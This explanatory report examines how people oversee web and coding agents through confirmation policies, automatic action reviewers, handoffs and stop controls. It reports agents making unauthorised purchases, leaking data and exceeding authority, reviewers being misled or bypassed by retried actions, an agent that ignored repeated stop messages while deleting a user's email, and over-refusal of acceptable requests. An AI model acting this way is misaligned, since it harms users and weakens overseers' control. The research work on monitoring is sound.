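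Unlike a confirmation, this pause doesn't depend on the model requesting it. But the software detects only whether the user is present, and a user can keep the page open without reading it. Watch mode also has to be active on the right sites. It apparently wasn't active on Instacart, since Operator carried on after Fowler walked away.

Supervision takes a lot of the user's time. Suppose watching the agent costs the user $2 per minute, the same as the one-minute confirmation in the earlier example. Watching a 20-minute hotel booking would then cost $40. If the agent has a 4% chance of making a $300 mistake, the expected loss is only $12, so watching costs more than it could save. Supervision makes more sense where one mistake could be very expensive, or where almost any click could do harm.

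### Refusing some tasks

OpenAI decided that some tasks were too risky even with the user's approval. Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and in a test of synthetic examples it refused 94% of them. According to The Washington Post, it was also supposed to refuse to fill in job applications.

ChatGPT agent refused 97.0% of prohibited financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89.0% of high-stakes ones such as transfers between accounts. The o3 version of Operator had refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks, and OpenAI doesn't explain the drop. An agent that doesn't refuse a transfer may still ask for confirmation, so the 11% of high-stakes tasks that ChatGPT agent didn't refuse wouldn't necessarily go through unnoticed.

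Refusals can also block harmless work. In OpenAI's tests of agent tasks, the original Operator refused 30% of acceptable requests, and the o3 version refused 13%. If an agent refuses to make a bank transfer, the user can do it themselves in a few minutes, but refusing every job application would remove one of the more useful things a web agent can do.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without the policy

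The most informative test of a confirmation policy compares the same model with and without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for browser and computer tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging, project management and sales tools. The tasks are designed to induce mistakes through ambiguous instructions, similar files or contacts, and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely.

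The policy is a set of instructions about when the agent must stop for approval, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages. Users get it by default. The table shows how often the agents caused harm or exceeded their authority:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
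| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol and by just over a third for Astra, whose overall rate barely changed. Astra did better without the policy than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did with it.

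Astra may still need to ask before consequential actions. OpenAI trained it to be careful with them and to follow confirmation policies, so it may pause before a purchase even without written instructions. The results cover bad outcomes but not how often each model asked for confirmation. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of tasks, so the small changes for Astra could be due to chance.

The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, possibly because an agent can leak data through a step that doesn't look like a decision, such as pasting a customer's details into the wrong form. The agent asks before sending a message because it recognises that it is sending one, but it may not recognise that it is leaking data.

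Even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in about one in 23 of the relevant tests. The rate in everyday use should be much lower, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes. But in some situations it could be higher than in the tests, since OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results.

### Approval rules for Dots

A confirmation policy is harder to apply when the agent works while the user is away. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch, in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, that Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

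OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for Dots and ranked it higher among the agent's instructions than the equivalent policy in Codex, its coding agent. Before launch, human testers tried to trick Dots by posing as colleagues, shops and other services. They found weaknesses in how Dots handled private information and asked for approval. OpenAI's revised policy fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the Dot never to ask permission.

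On a harder selection of the workplace tasks, Dots had a severe misaligned outcome in 0.84% of cases. This rate isn't comparable with Astra's 3.0% because it comes from different tasks and includes only severe outcomes.

Permission can also change during a long task. In one test, OpenAI changed what Dots were allowed to do partway through, and they adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. They did worse when they had to work out the limits themselves. In another test, a Dot completed a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without the user saying so. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the breaches was severe.

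A Dot might treat an old approval as if it still applied. If a user accepts a $50 cancellation fee for one trip, the agent could assume the same fee is fine for the next. Asking again for each payment prevents this.

For purchases, OpenAI added a control outside the model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reported that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reported that in December OpenAI extended Wallet from its most expensive personal plan to Plus subscribers in the US.

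Operator relied on the model to ask for confirmation. With Wallet, an agent that fails to ask can't complete the payment, because it has no card number to use. This protection presumably covers only payments made through Wallet. If the agent is logged in to a shop that has saved the user's card, as Operator was on Instacart, the user still depends on the agent to ask. A fingerprint also proves only that the user is there, not that they have checked the dates.

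Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants to give agents more control over purchases instead of requiring approval for every one. ChatGPT users can already turn off approval prompts for some connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Allow all actions" setting, which it labels as carrying elevated risk. The setting may be available for individual apps, but it isn't among the standard account-wide controls.

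### Replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer

Coding agents can run hundreds of commands in a session, and people approve nearly all of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor therefore let a second model review the risky ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process for its coding agent:

1. The software allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later.
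2. For any other action, a reviewing model makes a quick decision to allow or block it. It leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the reviewer considers the action again with more detailed reasoning and makes a final decision.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

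The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic measured two kinds of error:

| Test | Quick decision only | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed, from 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

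The second look removes almost all the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic, because those 52 actions came from real sessions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. It is also very uncertain, since about nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. On a travel site, it could likewise treat "sort out my booking" as permission to incur a cancellation fee.

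### Auto-review at OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor both call their reviewer Auto-review. OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of these and blocked seven. The agent then found a safer route in four of the blocked cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user got three prompts instead of 720.

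On synthetic cases where the agent did more than the user wanted, OpenAI's reviewer blocked 90.3% of the harmful actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent.

Cursor's version can read files before it decides, because whether a command that runs a program is safe depends on what the program does. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

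| Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Actions blocked in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode | 17% of 52 real cases | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 0.9% of reviewed actions |
| Cursor's Auto-review | Not published | About 4% of reviewed actions |

The table doesn't show which reviewer is best because the companies used different test cases, and Cursor's 4% includes blocks that were correct. Without a miss rate, readers can't tell whether Cursor's reviewer is usefully cautious or just blocks the wrong things.

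Results can also be far worse on other tasks. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 81.0% of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of 111 acceptable ones. The exact figures deserve little weight because the test was small and the account is second-hand, but they suggest that a miss rate measured on one company's internal incidents may not apply elsewhere.

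### Reviewers compared with people

People may miss more dangerous actions than a reviewer that misses 17% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one approval prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

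Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding the human check to auto mode would have made almost no difference.

The testers had less reason to be careful than real users, because the project wasn't theirs and nothing of theirs was at risk. The test also used obviously dangerous commands, which should be the easiest for a reviewer to catch. Anthropic itself says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

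Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This isn't a controlled comparison, because people may choose different modes for different work.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. In October, it announced it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. The published measurements are for Claude Code.

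### Why browser actions are harder to review

A shell command usually contains the information a reviewer needs. For example, a command to delete a folder names both the action and its target. A browser action might only be a click at a position on the screen, and a reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions couldn't tell whether the agent clicked "Pay" or "Back" without also seeing the page. But web pages can contain instructions planted by an attacker, which is one reason Anthropic hides the results of the agent's actions from its reviewer.

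A live website also has no sandbox. Much of the saving in OpenAI's example came from the 9,280 actions that needed no review because they could do little outside the sandbox. A web agent can scroll and read freely, but many of its clicks could change something on a server.

Anthropic has some results for browsers, though they concern attacks rather than mistakes. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents ten times on each of 72 scenarios containing hidden malicious instructions. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so most of the protection comes from the models themselves.

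OpenAI has adapted its reviewer for Dots, which do use a browser. The company tested the reviewer on 30 synthetic forbidden actions for each of six kinds of risk. It did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Anthropic found much the same weakness.

A reviewer that checks whether an action is permitted will also miss many ordinary mistakes. If the user asks for "a room in May" and the agent books the wrong weekend, the purchase is within the agent's authority, and only the user knows which weekend they meant.

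### Approve each act, or monitor and interrupt

If each consequential action needs approval, a person can stop a mistake before it has any effect. This assumes that the person reads the request, that the request is accurate, and that the person knows enough to judge it. If the model decides when to request approval, it also assumes that the model recognises consequential actions. Wallet removes that last assumption for payments by making approval a technical requirement.

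The argument for letting agents act freely under monitoring is that human attention is too unreliable to be the main safeguard. The agent works without asking, and when an action looks dangerous, a reviewer blocks it or calls in the user. This assumes that the reviewer understands what the user has authorised and that the agent doesn't try to get around a block. Newer models seem less likely to try. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past a reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar action, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

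The evidence that people approve coding commands carelessly applies less to an agent that asks for only a few confirmations. A user who had to approve all 64 browser operations in a typical successful ClawBench attempt would soon stop reading the prompts, but a confirmation policy might ask only once, before the payment. Most people can also judge "$400, 12–14 June, non-refundable" more easily than a shell command. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't accept everything automatically.

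People can still approve dangerous actions when prompts are rare. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. If hotel customers rejected mistakes at the same rate, a policy that asked before 92% of risky actions would prevent only about 16% of the mistakes (0.92 × 0.17).

For a web agent, the two approaches work best on different actions. A reviewer can check the many small clicks that might change something, since constant prompts would exhaust the user. The user should approve payments and important messages, because these depend on preferences that a reviewer can't know. Monitoring that only raises an alarm afterwards can't replace this approval. Fowler's credit card app alerted him within minutes, but he had already paid for the eggs.

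## Passing control to a person and back

After the hotel timeout, the user may be able to find out in a minute whether the hotel charged the card. A handoff to the user may include a takeover, in which the user operates the agent's browser directly. If the user returns control to the agent, the handoff ends with a handback.

### The steps of a handoff

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, rents out remote browsers for agents and scripts through a service called Browser Run. Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* (2026) announced the first version of its handoff in April. A person could open the live browser and take over, but the script controlling the browser had to keep checking the page to find out when they had finished. In July, Cloudflare added a structured version, which Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes:

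1. The script reaches a page that needs a person, such as a login that requires a code from the user's phone.
2. The script creates a link to the live page and sends it to the person, for example by email or Slack.
3. The script requests a handoff, with written instructions and an optional time limit, and waits.
4. The person opens the link, works in the same browser, and presses "Done" or "Failed".
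5. The script receives the result, including a reason if the handoff failed, and decides whether to continue.

The agent freezes in step 3 only because the script waits. Cloudflare's *Live View* warns that scripts can still control the browser while someone watches through a read-only link. If a second process is using the same browser, it could click "Pay" while the user is reading the page. A safer harness would reject every command from the agent, except those that keep the browser open, until the user hands back control.

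### Keeping the browser open

A Browser Run handoff depends on three separate time limits, which Cloudflare's *Limits* and the two guides set out:

| What ends | Default | Longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The handoff | Never | 30 minutes, if the developer sets a limit |
| The chance to open the link | After 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| The browser, if idle | After 1 minute | 20 minutes |

The time limits on a handoff and on its link can easily conflict. Cloudflare's sample code sets a ten-minute handoff with a link that the person must open within five minutes. A user who sees the message after seven minutes would find that the link has expired even though the handoff is still active.

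The script can keep the browser open by sending it a command at least once in each idle period, but Browser Run still closes browsers when Cloudflare releases a new version. At Browserbase, another company that rents out browsers, a connection can close after ten minutes without data, and a session that has ended can't restart.

Closing the browser loses the temporary state, so the harness should save the page, its address, the form entries and any order number before it contacts the user.

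The website has its own time limits too. While the agent waits, the hotel's site may log the user out, empty the basket or raise the price, even if the browser stays open.

### When nobody answers

Cloudflare suggests limits of two to three minutes for quick requests and 10 to 15 for complex ones. These make sense for an operator whose job is to respond, but a user who has left an agent working overnight won't answer in 15 minutes. The agent needs a default for when no answer comes, and the right one depends on how far the task has got:

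| State of the task | Default |
|---|---|
| The agent has submitted nothing | Save the details and wait, then check the price again |
| The agent has made a booking with a deadline for free cancellation | Wait until shortly before the deadline, then cancel if the user has allowed it |
| The agent has pressed "Pay" and doesn't know the result | End with a report, without paying again or cancelling |

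The second case can be hard to decide. Suppose the agent has booked a $400 room but can't find a suitable flight, and free cancellation ends at midnight. If there is a 20% chance that the user no longer wants the room, keeping it costs 0.20 × $400 = $80 on average. If the user still wants the room after the agent cancels, booking it again might cost $60 more, so cancelling costs 0.80 × $60 = $48 on average. Cancelling is cheaper on average, but the agent still needs permission.

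An agent shouldn't treat a person's silence as permission. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share. It requires software to be able to distinguish a deliberate "I should not decide this" from silence or a timeout. In Cloudflare's system, the wait ends both when a person presses "Failed" and when time runs out, so the script should check why the wait ended before it acts.

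If the agent ends with a report, the report shouldn't rely on the browser session's status. Browserbase marks a session "completed" even if the developer's script crashed and disconnected. H Company's *Handling failures*, a guide for developers who use its agents, warns that a "completed" session may not have done what the user asked. It tells developers to check a separate field for the outcome, but that field contains the agent's own assessment, which could be wrong.

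### Writing the handoff message

Cloudflare recommends specific instructions, such as asking the person to review a basket and press "Done" if they approve it. A short instruction is enough when the page shows everything the person needs. After the hotel timeout, the page shows only an error, so the agent has to explain what happened. Agents often leave out part of this explanation, as the tickets from stuck coding agents showed.

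A good message for the hotel timeout might look like this:

> **Please check whether the hotel charged your card. Don't pay again yet.**
>
> **Goal:** Book a double room for 12–14 May for $400 in total.
>
> **Done:** I entered your details and pressed "Pay" once, at 15:42. The order number was 58213.
>
> **Uncertain:** The page timed out. Your bookings page was empty at 15:44 and 15:55, and I found no confirmation email. The hotel may still have charged you, with or without making a booking.
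>
> **Don't repeat:** Neither of us should pay for this stay again until the hotel confirms that the first payment failed and won't go through later.
>
> **Why I stopped:** I can't see your card account.
>
> **Options:** You can look for a $400 charge in your banking app, call the hotel with the order number, or ask me to keep checking for a booking.
>
> **If you don't reply:** I'll check once more at 18:00 and send you a report. I won't pay or cancel anything.

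The request and the warning come first because a phone notification may show only the first line. The message gives the times of the two checks so the user can see that an empty page is weak evidence. It also asks for confirmation from the hotel because a charge can take a while to appear in a banking app.

### How a condition turns into a suggestion

A handoff message can mention a condition without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this in handoffs between AI agents. Each test used an invented office task with an unmet condition. In one, the task was to send a summary about a vendor outside the company before a deadline, but the required security approval was missing. Three separate model calls handled each task:

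1. A reviewer read the full record and identified the missing approval.
2. A writer produced the handoff, for example as a summary, plan or note.
3. An executor read the handoff, but not the full policy, and chose an action.

In the vendor example, the writer called the approval a "formality" that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

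The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model set-ups. The reviewer identified the condition in every run, so any loss happened afterwards. The researchers compared several ways of writing the handoff:

| How the writer handled the condition | Handoffs that weakened or lost it | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
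| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it in a format designed to preserve it | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Repeated summarising damaged the most handoffs but led to only about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the next agent. A handoff can therefore be damaged even when the result is safe.

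Sun and colleagues then ran 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through each of two executor set-ups. The executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The researchers then restored four facts: that the agent must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. With all four restored, the executors chose no forbidden actions.

The order to stop mattered most. In a related test, executors took a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs without any repair, in 73.4% when only a statement of the missing approval was added to the handoff, and in none when only the order to stop was added. For the hotel, this suggests that "the payment status is unknown" would be much less effective at preventing a second payment than "don't pay again until the hotel confirms that the first payment failed".

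Reminding the executor to check for authorisation before acting also reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But the handoff was still damaged, so the next agent to read it could make the same mistake.

The percentages probably don't reflect how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed most of the handoff styles to put pressure on the condition, and they told the executor to trust the handoff and not to treat caveats as reasons to stop. Results also varied widely between models. Across all handoff styles, GPT-5.4 mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 58.3% of runs with reasoning on. A person who receives a weak summary can also ask questions or look at the site, which these executors couldn't do.

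The basic risk still applies to a web agent, which may summarise its own history several times during a long task. The harness should copy binding conditions word for word instead of letting the model rewrite them. It should also enforce the most important ones itself, for example by blocking a second payment after the timeout.

### Passwords and card details during a takeover

People often take over to type something the agent shouldn't see, such as a password or card number. The harness should stop taking screenshots and reading the page during the takeover. Otherwise, what they type could end up in the model's context, and later in a log or summary.

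Session recordings may also expose passwords. Cloudflare's *Session recording* describes an optional feature that captures page changes, mouse movements and keyboard events. The replay hides text typed into form fields, but developers can also retrieve the browser's network requests, including their contents where available, and a login form normally sends the password in a request. Cloudflare keeps recordings for 30 days, so developers who turn this feature on should check whether it stores passwords.

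Browserless' *Session Replay* describes a similar recorder from another browser company. The recorder masks typed text while a person is connected through an interactive link, which hides passwords and one-time codes in the replay.

The link to the live browser also needs protection. Browser Use, which makes software for web agents, tells developers to treat its live link as a credential because anyone who has it can operate the browser. If a script posts the link in a shared Slack channel, anyone in the channel could use the account the user has just logged in to. Sending the link privately and having it expire soon after the handoff would be safer.

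The person also needs to know which site they are typing into. Cloudflare's handoff works only in a view that shows a single page, apparently without the browser's address bar. If the agent has followed a link to a fake login page, the person might not notice. The harness could get the real address from the browser, not from the agent's description, and display it beside the page.

Even if the password is hidden from the agent, the login cookie stays in the browser after the handback. A user who logs in to fix one booking may therefore give the agent access to every booking in the account and any saved cards. If only one step needs the login, the user should complete that step and log out before the handback, or the harness should end the session once the agent has completed it.

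### Reading the page again after a handback

When the user returns control, the agent's last screenshot is out of date. The user may have closed a pop-up, logged in to a different account or changed the booking. If the agent makes the click it had planned before the handoff, it may hit whatever is now in that position.

When the user presses "Done", the agent learns very little about what changed. After the hotel timeout, the user may have found the charge, confirmed that there wasn't one, or paid for the room themselves. One of Cloudflare's samples continues as soon as the person presses "Done" on a login. Another, which uses the older method, waits until a username appears in the page's code and then reads it. Checking the page is more reliable and also shows which account the person used. A harness could wait for "Done" and then check the page.

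A careful handback would go like this:

1. The harness discards the agent's planned action and its old view of the page.
2. The agent reads the current page, the open tabs and, if relevant, the list of bookings.
3. The agent compares what it finds with the saved record and lists the differences.
4. The agent updates the plan, or asks the user if a difference is unclear.
5. The harness checks whether earlier approvals still apply. Approval for a $400 room doesn't cover a $460 one.
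6. The agent continues from the current page, without repeating the step that led to the handoff.

The last step needs attention because some agent frameworks can run a tool again when the agent resumes.

The agent also needs to be told when a change was deliberate. Suppose the user moves the stay from 12 May to 13 May because of a late train. A critic that still has the original goal would treat the new date as an error and might rewind the browser, undoing the user's decision. To prevent this, CHAP records each human edit as a before-and-after comparison with a reason, such as "arrival changed from 12 to 13 May, later train". Cloudflare's session recording wouldn't help at this point because it is available only after the browser closes.

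### Summer Yue's inbox and the stop control

A handoff assumes that the agent stops when it should. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, couldn't stop an agent that was deleting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, is open source, runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It worked on her inbox by running commands instead of clicking in a browser, but a web agent could fail in the same way.

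*11 posts tagged "openclaw"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the agent's history to make room for more. Yue said her instruction disappeared in the process.

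A screenshot shows her trying to intervene:

| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | Asked what was going on |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and shut down its processes. By then, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

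Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). The details come from her own posts and screenshots, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes them as reported rather than established.

OpenClaw apparently had a working stop command. PC Gamer (2026) noted a reply to Yue claiming that the single word "stop" would have ended the task. She had sent several variations but never the word by itself. The next day's release recognised more phrases, according to the Openclaw Newsletter. The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* includes all three commands in Yue's screenshot.

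A longer list helps, but a frightened user might type "No!! Those are my tax emails", which isn't on it. By default, OpenClaw passes any other message to the agent at the "next model boundary", the next time the model is due to run. That message stops the agent only if the current command finishes and the model then reads the message, interprets it as an order to stop, and follows it. A command that deletes emails in a loop could delete many of them before the model reads the message.

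The model is also the part that has gone wrong. An agent that has lost the instruction to wait may see a vague objection as a comment on its work, and a model that is confidently mistaken has no reason to stop. The stop control should therefore work even if the model ignores it. In a web agent, a stop button could make the harness do the following, without consulting the model:

- Reject all further browser commands.
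- End any running scripts and background tasks.
- Cancel scheduled work and pause any other agents on the same task.
- Save the current page and the list of actions for the user.

OpenClaw's current instructions still rely on the model to end some background processes, because the user has to ask the agent to run a command that kills them.

The user must also be able to reach the stop button. Yue could start the agent from a phone but couldn't stop it from there that evening. If the harness freezes, the user needs another way to cut off the agent's access, such as changing the password or logging out all devices in the website's account settings.

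Even a perfect stop control can't recall a request that has already left the browser. If the user presses it just after the agent clicks "Pay", the hotel may still charge the card, so the harness should record the payment as "unknown".

Afterwards, OpenClaw apologised to Yue and wrote itself a permanent rule to get approval before acting. That rule still depends on the model reading and following it. Since Yue had asked only for suggestions, giving the agent permission to read her email but not delete it would have been safer.

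## How people supervise and take over

A handoff helps only if the person taking over can see what is wrong. In studies of people working alongside agents, participants quickly freed agents that were visibly stuck but were much worse at noticing plausible results that were wrong.

### Watching every step

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that lets an agent and a person share one browser. Before each step, the agent highlights the button or box it plans to use, explains why, and waits up to five seconds. If the user does nothing, the agent acts. The user can pause it, do some steps by hand and press "resume". CowPilot records the user's clicks and typing, and a model rewrites them in the same form as the agent's own actions. When the agent resumes, it therefore has a record of what the user did, which it wouldn't get from a "Done" button alone.

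The researchers tested CowPilot on 27 WebArena tasks across five sites, with three of themselves as the users:

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, people did 15.2% of the steps and took over less than once per task on average. They usually stepped in when the agent repeated an invalid action or clicked something obviously wrong, such as "Customers" when it needed an order. In one task, the agent couldn't find a forum called "space". A person opened the forum, and the agent found the right post and finished the task.

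The gain over the agent alone is large, but the lead over a person alone is less than two tasks out of 27, which could easily be chance. The users were also the people who had built the tool. Huq and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the runs may have affected the comparison, since someone who has just watched an agent fail at a task knows where to step in.

The Llama results show that supervising a weak agent can be worse than doing the task yourself. People did almost half of the steps and still completed fewer tasks than they did alone.

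The 15.2% figure also leaves out most of the work of supervising. The person had to watch every step to catch the wrong ones, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### Why people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how 20 ordinary users behaved when using CowPilot on the live web. Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice, with GPT-4o as the agent. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, has 400 trajectories.

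The paper reports incompatible figures for how much people did. In the text, there are 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, which would make the human share 35%. In the table of averages, people took 1.6 of 8.7 steps on the set tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 on the others, or about 16% overall. The averages seem more reliable because the same table shows people in control for 16% to 20% of the time. Going by the averages, users took about the same share of steps as the researchers did in the CowPilot test.

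Users stepped in for three main reasons. The first was to correct errors, such as when the agent chose a location filter before finishing a product search or got stuck in a loop. The second was to enforce a preference. Sometimes the agent had ignored an instruction, such as a $100 limit on shoes, and sometimes the user hadn't given one. Someone who asked for toothpaste might realise they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent choosing. The third was to deal with awkward page elements, including dropdown menus and CAPTCHAs. Some users also took over in advance to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo, especially if the agent had already failed at the same task.

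The researchers sorted the users into four groups by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it, and whether they gave control back:

| Style | How often they stepped in | When | Whether they gave control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively, for short periods | Earlier in the task | Consistently |
| Hands-on | Often, with many steps | Fairly late | Some of the time |
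| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Rarely |

The researchers chose the number of groups, and 20 people are too few to show that these are the natural divisions. The differences still matter for design. A hands-off user won't notice that the hotel agent has picked June, so the agent has to ask. A takeover user will probably make the payment themselves, so the agent needs to leave them a form they can check quickly.

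CowCorpus contains little evidence about costly mistakes. About 58% of the tasks people chose were searches for information, and only about 5% involved buying or booking. Users could also try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the collaboration probably looks smoother than it was.

### Predicting when a user will step in

If an agent could predict when its user would step in, it could ask at those moments and leave the user alone otherwise. The CowCorpus researchers trained models to do this. Before each action, the model sees the page, the history and the proposed action, and predicts either "ask the user" or "continue". The test set had 251 steps, and users had stepped in at 37 of them. The counts in this table follow from the published rates:

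| Method | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms | Accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no extra training | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The timing score rewards a model for predicting an intervention at exactly the right step and penalises earlier false alarms:

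score = σ(*c* − 0.2 × Σ*d*²) / σ(1)

Here *c* is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at the right step and 0 if it doesn't, *d* is how many steps too early each false alarm came, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct prediction with no false alarms scores 1. If the model also raised a false alarm two steps earlier, the score falls to 0.75. (As printed, the formula would give 0.68 to a model that never asks, but the paper reports 0, so the researchers presumably count a missed intervention as 0.)

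The best score, 0.303, is low. The trained Gemma model missed 29 of the 37 interventions and was only as accurate as an agent that never asks. The paper's headline improvement, between 61.4% and 63.4%, compares the trained models with their untrained versions, which were very poor. Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step and was right 23.9% of the time. Training raised its accuracy to 85.3%, a gain of 61.4 percentage points. It also made Gemma much less annoying than Claude, which correctly predicted four more interventions but raised almost seven times as many false alarms.

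A model trained this way also learns when users *did* step in, which isn't always when they should have. If people tend to overlook wrong dates, the model learns that wrong dates need no attention. The rule for asking, which weighs the chance and size of a mistake against the user's time, avoids this problem but needs an estimate of that chance.

### Rated usefulness is not task success

The CowCorpus researchers then built the prediction model into a new version of the extension, PlowPilot, which prompts the user for help only when the model predicts they will step in. Sixteen people tried it, four of them from the original 20. On six questions, they rated it on average 36.8% better than the original users had rated CowPilot.

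The questions covered things like whether people felt in control, whether the agent followed their preferences, and whether their effort was worthwhile. None measured whether the agent completed more tasks, and the paper doesn't report a success rate for either version. An agent could get higher ratings just by bothering people less, even if it made more mistakes.

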